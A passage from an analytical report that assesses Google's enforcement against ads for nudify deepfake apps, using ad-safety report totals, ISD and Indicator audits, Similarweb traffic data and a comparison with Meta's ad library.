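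Google told TTP that it had suspended apps that broke its rules and had restricted related search terms in the store. By 28 September it had removed six of the apps, according to EconoTimes.

In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harms, searched Apple's and Google's app stores with terms commonly used to promote nudify apps and easily found such apps. By June the same terms no longer brought them up, and ISD concluded in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that both stores had acted. This may be partly because Apple and Google had removed 43 apps that Indicator had flagged to them, which Indicator announced on 4 June.

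The two findings are compatible. ISD searched with the trade's usual terms, and Google had blocked several obvious ones by the time of TTP's autumn test. TTP counted more kinds of app and still reached nudify apps through broader terms that Google could hardly block, such as "face swap" and "AI video generator". Google had apparently made nudify apps much harder to find in its store with obvious search terms, which is the best evidence of improvement in any of these tests. But ISD recorded which apps appeared, not which had paid for placement, and blocking words in Google Play does not prevent ads on Google Search.

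Operators can also adapt by leaving out words like "undress". Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reported in November that researchers had uncovered a network of more than 400 nudify apps and websites. The apps pose as harmless tools and reveal a deepfake interface only after installation. The report covers app listings, but the same disguise would work in an ad, and a tester who searched for "undress" would be unlikely to see it.

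## What enforcement totals and traffic data show

Google sees every ad an operator submits, including disguised ones that testers would not find by searching. Each spring it publishes totals of the ads it blocked in the previous year, but its reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 include no separate figure for nudify services or deepfake pornography.

### Google's annual totals

The latest figures come from Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, published in April 2026. The older ones are in the reports for 2024 and 2023.

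| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.5 billion | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Of these, for adult or sexual content | 94.6 million | 122.5 million | 321 million |
| Of these, for inappropriate content | 39.6 million | 42 million | 147 million |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 12.7 million | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |
| Publisher pages acted against | 2.1 billion | 1.3 billion | 480 million |
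| Of these, for sexual content | 1.8 billion | 1.2 billion | 409 million |

The row for inappropriate content comes closest to measuring enforcement of the ban, because the deepfake clause is part of that policy. But the policy also covers hateful and shocking material, and Google may count one ad under several policies, so some nudify ads may also be in the sexual content row.

Google enforced the clause for the last seven months of 2024, and its count for inappropriate content rose by only 2.4 million that year. The count more than tripled in 2025, but this is not good evidence that the ban worked, because Google blocked far more ads of most kinds that year and may have changed how it sorts them. The trade site PPC Land noticed that the number of ads Google restricted fell by almost half, and suggested that some had moved into the "blocked or removed" total. Google has not confirmed this.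 Even a separate count of blocked nudify ads would be ambiguous, since it could rise if operators tried more often or if Google got better at catching them.

Google also reported that it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion ads before anyone saw them. That leaves up to 83 million ads that had already run when Google caught them in 2025, or about 227,000 a day. These figures exclude ads that ran without Google noticing. Elsewhere in the report, Google claimed to have blocked over 99% of "policy-violating ads" before they ran. That would be a stronger claim, because the total would have to include violating ads that Google missed, and nobody knows how many there were.

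The 99% is also an average over every kind of bad ad, and inappropriate content makes up less than 2% of the total. Google's success rate for nudify ads could therefore be much worse than 99% without visibly affecting the average. In the implausible extreme where all 83 million ads caught late were inappropriate content, more than half of the ads Google blocked under that policy would have run first, and the overall rate would still be 99%.

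### Fewer suspended accounts

Google suspended 36% fewer advertiser accounts in 2025 than in 2024 but blocked many more ads. The number of ads blocked per suspended account rose from about 130 to about 333. Google seems to have shifted towards blocking individual ads, which would be odd under a rule that requires suspension on detection.

Google attributes the drop in suspensions to its Gemini models, which it says identify an advertiser's intent more accurately and reduced incorrect suspensions by 80%. This is probably only part of the explanation. If fewer mistakes accounted for the entire drop of 14.3 million, about 17.9 million of the 2024 suspensions, or 46%, would have been incorrect, and Google has not acknowledged an error rate that high. Fraudulent sign-ups may also have fallen. Google suspended the vast majority of the 2024 accounts before they had served an ad, and it described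 false payment details and business impersonation as early warning signs. Because the total depends so much on fraud at sign-up, suspensions of nudify operators would barely affect it.

The drop doesn't show that Google stopped applying the penalty to nudify services. The totals cover all its policies, and most violations bring a warning first. Google could be suspending every nudify advertiser it identifies while being more lenient with advertisers that break other rules, such as those on trademarks.

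By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new responsive search ads, the main format in Google Search, according to PPC Land. If its software rejects an ad for an undressing app but Google doesn't suspend the account, the operator learns which wording failed and can try another. We can't judge how often this happens because Google doesn't publish how many accounts it suspended under the deepfake clause or how many ads it rejected under the clause without suspending anyone.

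Google's identity checks should make it harder for suspended operators to return, because a new account under the same verified name links back to the old one. But many operators seem well prepared for these checks. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 nudify sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that each appeared to share an operator, as well as companies registered as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. An operator with several companies may be able to verify each as a separate advertiser.

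### The 1.8 billion pages

The largest figure related to sexual content in Google's 2023 report, 1.8 billion, counts publisher enforcement, meaning web pages where Google blocked or restricted its ads because of sexual content and the owner lost revenue. *Our 2023 Ads Safety Report* (Lennox, 2024) describes this work as "removing our ads from publisher pages". Google blocked 94.6 million ads for adult content that year, about a nineteenth of that number. Any account of the ban that cites 1.8 billion removed ads has confused the two figures.

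The confusion matters because the number of pages fell by 77% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of blocked ads more than tripled. Somebody who mistook the pages for ads would conclude that Google had far fewer sexual ads to remove after the ban.

*AI Helps Google Double Bad Advertiser Account Suspensions to 12.7 Million* (TheWrap, 2024) correctly reported the 1.8 billion figure a month before Google announced the ban. *Sexual content is the top reason ads are being removed from Google* (Gray, 2026) supported its headline with the 409 million publisher violations, but sexual content ranked eighth in Google's worldwide list of reasons for blocking ads. The headline may be true of Australia, where Gray reported that sexual content was the most common advertising violation.

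These totals could include pages from nudify sites that carried Google's ads as well as pages of ordinary pornography, and Google does not separate the two.

### Where the visitors come from

ISD has also published the best data on how much nudify services depend on ads. It used Similarweb's estimates for the ten most visited nudify sites, which received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. The descriptions below follow Similarweb's *Marketing Channels*, *Display Advertising Traffic* and *Ad Networks*.

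| Source of visit | Visits | Share | What Similarweb counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Typed addresses, bookmarks and many links in messaging apps |
| Organic search | 40.3 million | 25% | Unpaid results on any search engine |
| Referrals | 26 million | 16.1% | Links on other sites, including ads bought directly from a site |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Links on social platforms, plus clicks from ad networks that Similarweb doesn't recognise |
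| Display ads | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Clicks through known ad networks, Google's or anyone else's |
| Paid search | 1,406 | Under 0.001% | Sponsored results on any search engine |

ISD labelled the last row only "Paid", but it almost certainly means paid search. If so, sponsored results on all search engines together brought these ten sites about 16 visits a day. Similarweb's figures are modelled estimates, and one this small could easily be wrong by a large factor. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, it would be less than a tenth of a percent of the traffic.

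Display ads were more important, but we don't know what share of the 4.4 million visits came through Google. Porn sites have an obvious audience for these services, so ad networks that specialise in those sites may well have supplied most of the visits.

YouTube sent 1.82 million visits, nearly a third of the social media total and far more than paid search. ISD found many YouTube videos promoting specific nudify apps, some with information on how to get promo codes. Google doesn't sell these endorsements, but it could remove them under YouTube's rules on external links. A few of the visits may have come from YouTube ads that Similarweb didn't recognise as ads.

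These shares probably understate the role of ads. Similarweb classifies each visit separately, so if a customer clicks on a banner once and then returns twenty times through a bookmark, only one of the 21 visits is attributed to the ad. Its channel data also exclude traffic inside apps, so they would not include a customer who installs a nudify app from a sponsored listing on Google Play.

The choice of sites matters even more, because the ten largest are a poor place to look for customers who came through ads. In an audit of Meta's platforms, Indicator (2026) found that nudify ads typically promoted smaller services, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads. The most popular services often relied on referrals from adult sites and content creators, and seemed to have steady repeat customers.

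ISD also used a broad definition, so its list includes face-swap tools and general image or video editors that lack safeguards. Its top ten averaged about 54 million visits a month, whereas ten of the leading nudify sites in Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) had just over 10 million in October 2025. The difference in dates can't explain a gap that large. Many people probably visit some of ISD's ten sites for reasons other than making nude images.

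None of this can show what the ban did, because ISD's figures begin 18 months after enforcement started. The very low figure for paid search might mean that Google shut these sites out, or that they had never bought many search ads. A before-and-after comparison may be possible, because Similarweb recalculated 37 months of data in April 2026, which would take its record back to about a year before the ban. But the comparison would work only for sites that kept the same domain throughout, and operators change domains to escape enforcement.

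The ban did not noticeably shrink the trade. Indicator found traffic to the ten sites it tracked rose 4% in the six months to October 2025. Clothoff, one of the best-known services, had 1.98 million visits to its main domain that month, more than twice its monthly average from the previous winter and spring.

### Google's changes to organic search

Organic search brought the ten sites ISD studied almost 29,000 times as many visits as paid search. Some of the organic visits came from other search engines, and some came from people who already knew a service and searched for its name. Still, a change in Google's unpaid rankings could affect far more visits to these sites than any ban on search ads.

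Google changed its search rankings in 2024, mainly to protect people depicted in deepfakes. In *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, Higham (2024) announced on 31 July that when someone succeeded in having a fake explicit image removed, Google would also remove duplicates and try to filter explicit results from similar searches about that person. For searches that combined a name with a request for such images, Google would try to show news articles and other non-explicit pages instead. Higham reported that changes made earlier in the year had already reduced exposure to explicit image results on these searches by over 70%. Higham also announced the demotion of whole sites with many removals.

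This probably hurt sites that host deepfakes. In early May, before the July announcement, US desktop search traffic to MrDeepFakes, then the largest such site, was 21% below its average for the previous six months, according to Similarweb data that Search Engine Roundtable relayed from Bloomberg. The site depended heavily on search, which Indicator found supplied 60% of its traffic that June through organic results. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar tested search engines in 2024 and again in 2025. Its *Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* (2025) concluded that they were contributing far less to the spread of manipulated sexual material than a year earlier.

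Nudify services mostly escaped the site-wide demotion because they rarely host the images they make, and they still appeared in later searches. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (2025) found at least one such tool in the first 20 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing for each of the searches "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app". *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025), a Dutch study by Offlimits, found sites that discuss and promote nudify services among Google's first results. The ad rule stops such sites from buying a place at the top of the results, but it doesn't prevent them from appearing there unpaid.

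### Why Meta's count is higher

Researchers have found far more nudify ads on Meta's platforms than on Google's. In 2025, Indicator counted more than 25,000 on Facebook and Instagram across several audits. Indicator (2026) found at least 11,336 between February and early September 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of these and took no action on 1,616. More than half of the ads found in 2026 (5,909) promoted sites or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around its moderation.

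Nobody has a comparable total for Google, in large part because its ad library is harder to search than Meta's. Researchers can search Meta's Ad Library for a keyword such as "undress" and find ads from companies they didn't know about. ISD used searches of this kind to find one nudify ad that had appeared more than 600 times. Google's Ads Transparency Center, which Lennox described as a hub of "all ads from verified advertisers", lets researchers search by advertiser or website name but not by the wording of the ads. They can easily check an advertiser they already suspect, but have difficulty finding new ones.

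Google's archive may also be missing the ads most relevant to the ban. Google reported that verified advertisers accounted for over 90% of the ads people saw in 2024, so up to a tenth came from advertisers it had not verified. Those advertisers could well include nudify operators with new accounts.

The counts also measure slightly different things. Indicator's total can include hundreds of copies of one ad. A Google advertiser can supply up to 15 headlines and four descriptions for a single search ad, and Google's software combines them differently for different searches. One Google ad might therefore be equivalent to many ads on Meta.

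Meta probably ran more nudify ads than Google. Its platforms show pictures and videos to people who are not looking for anything in particular, which suits these ads, and Indicator repeatedly found thousands of them there. But the higher count is weak evidence about Google, because researchers would have found many more ads on Meta even if the two companies had run the same number.

A researcher could improve on this by searching Google's ad library for the advertisers and sites found in Meta's. Swap Faces in Videos, an app with more than 100,000 downloads on Google Play, looks worth checking. It ran hundreds of ads on Meta, and Indicator noticed a user review complaining that the app had used the reviewer's likeness in YouTube ads. Google removed the app from its store after Indicator asked about it. A single review is weak evidence that the YouTube ads existed, but searching Google's library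 for the developer's name might confirm whether they did.
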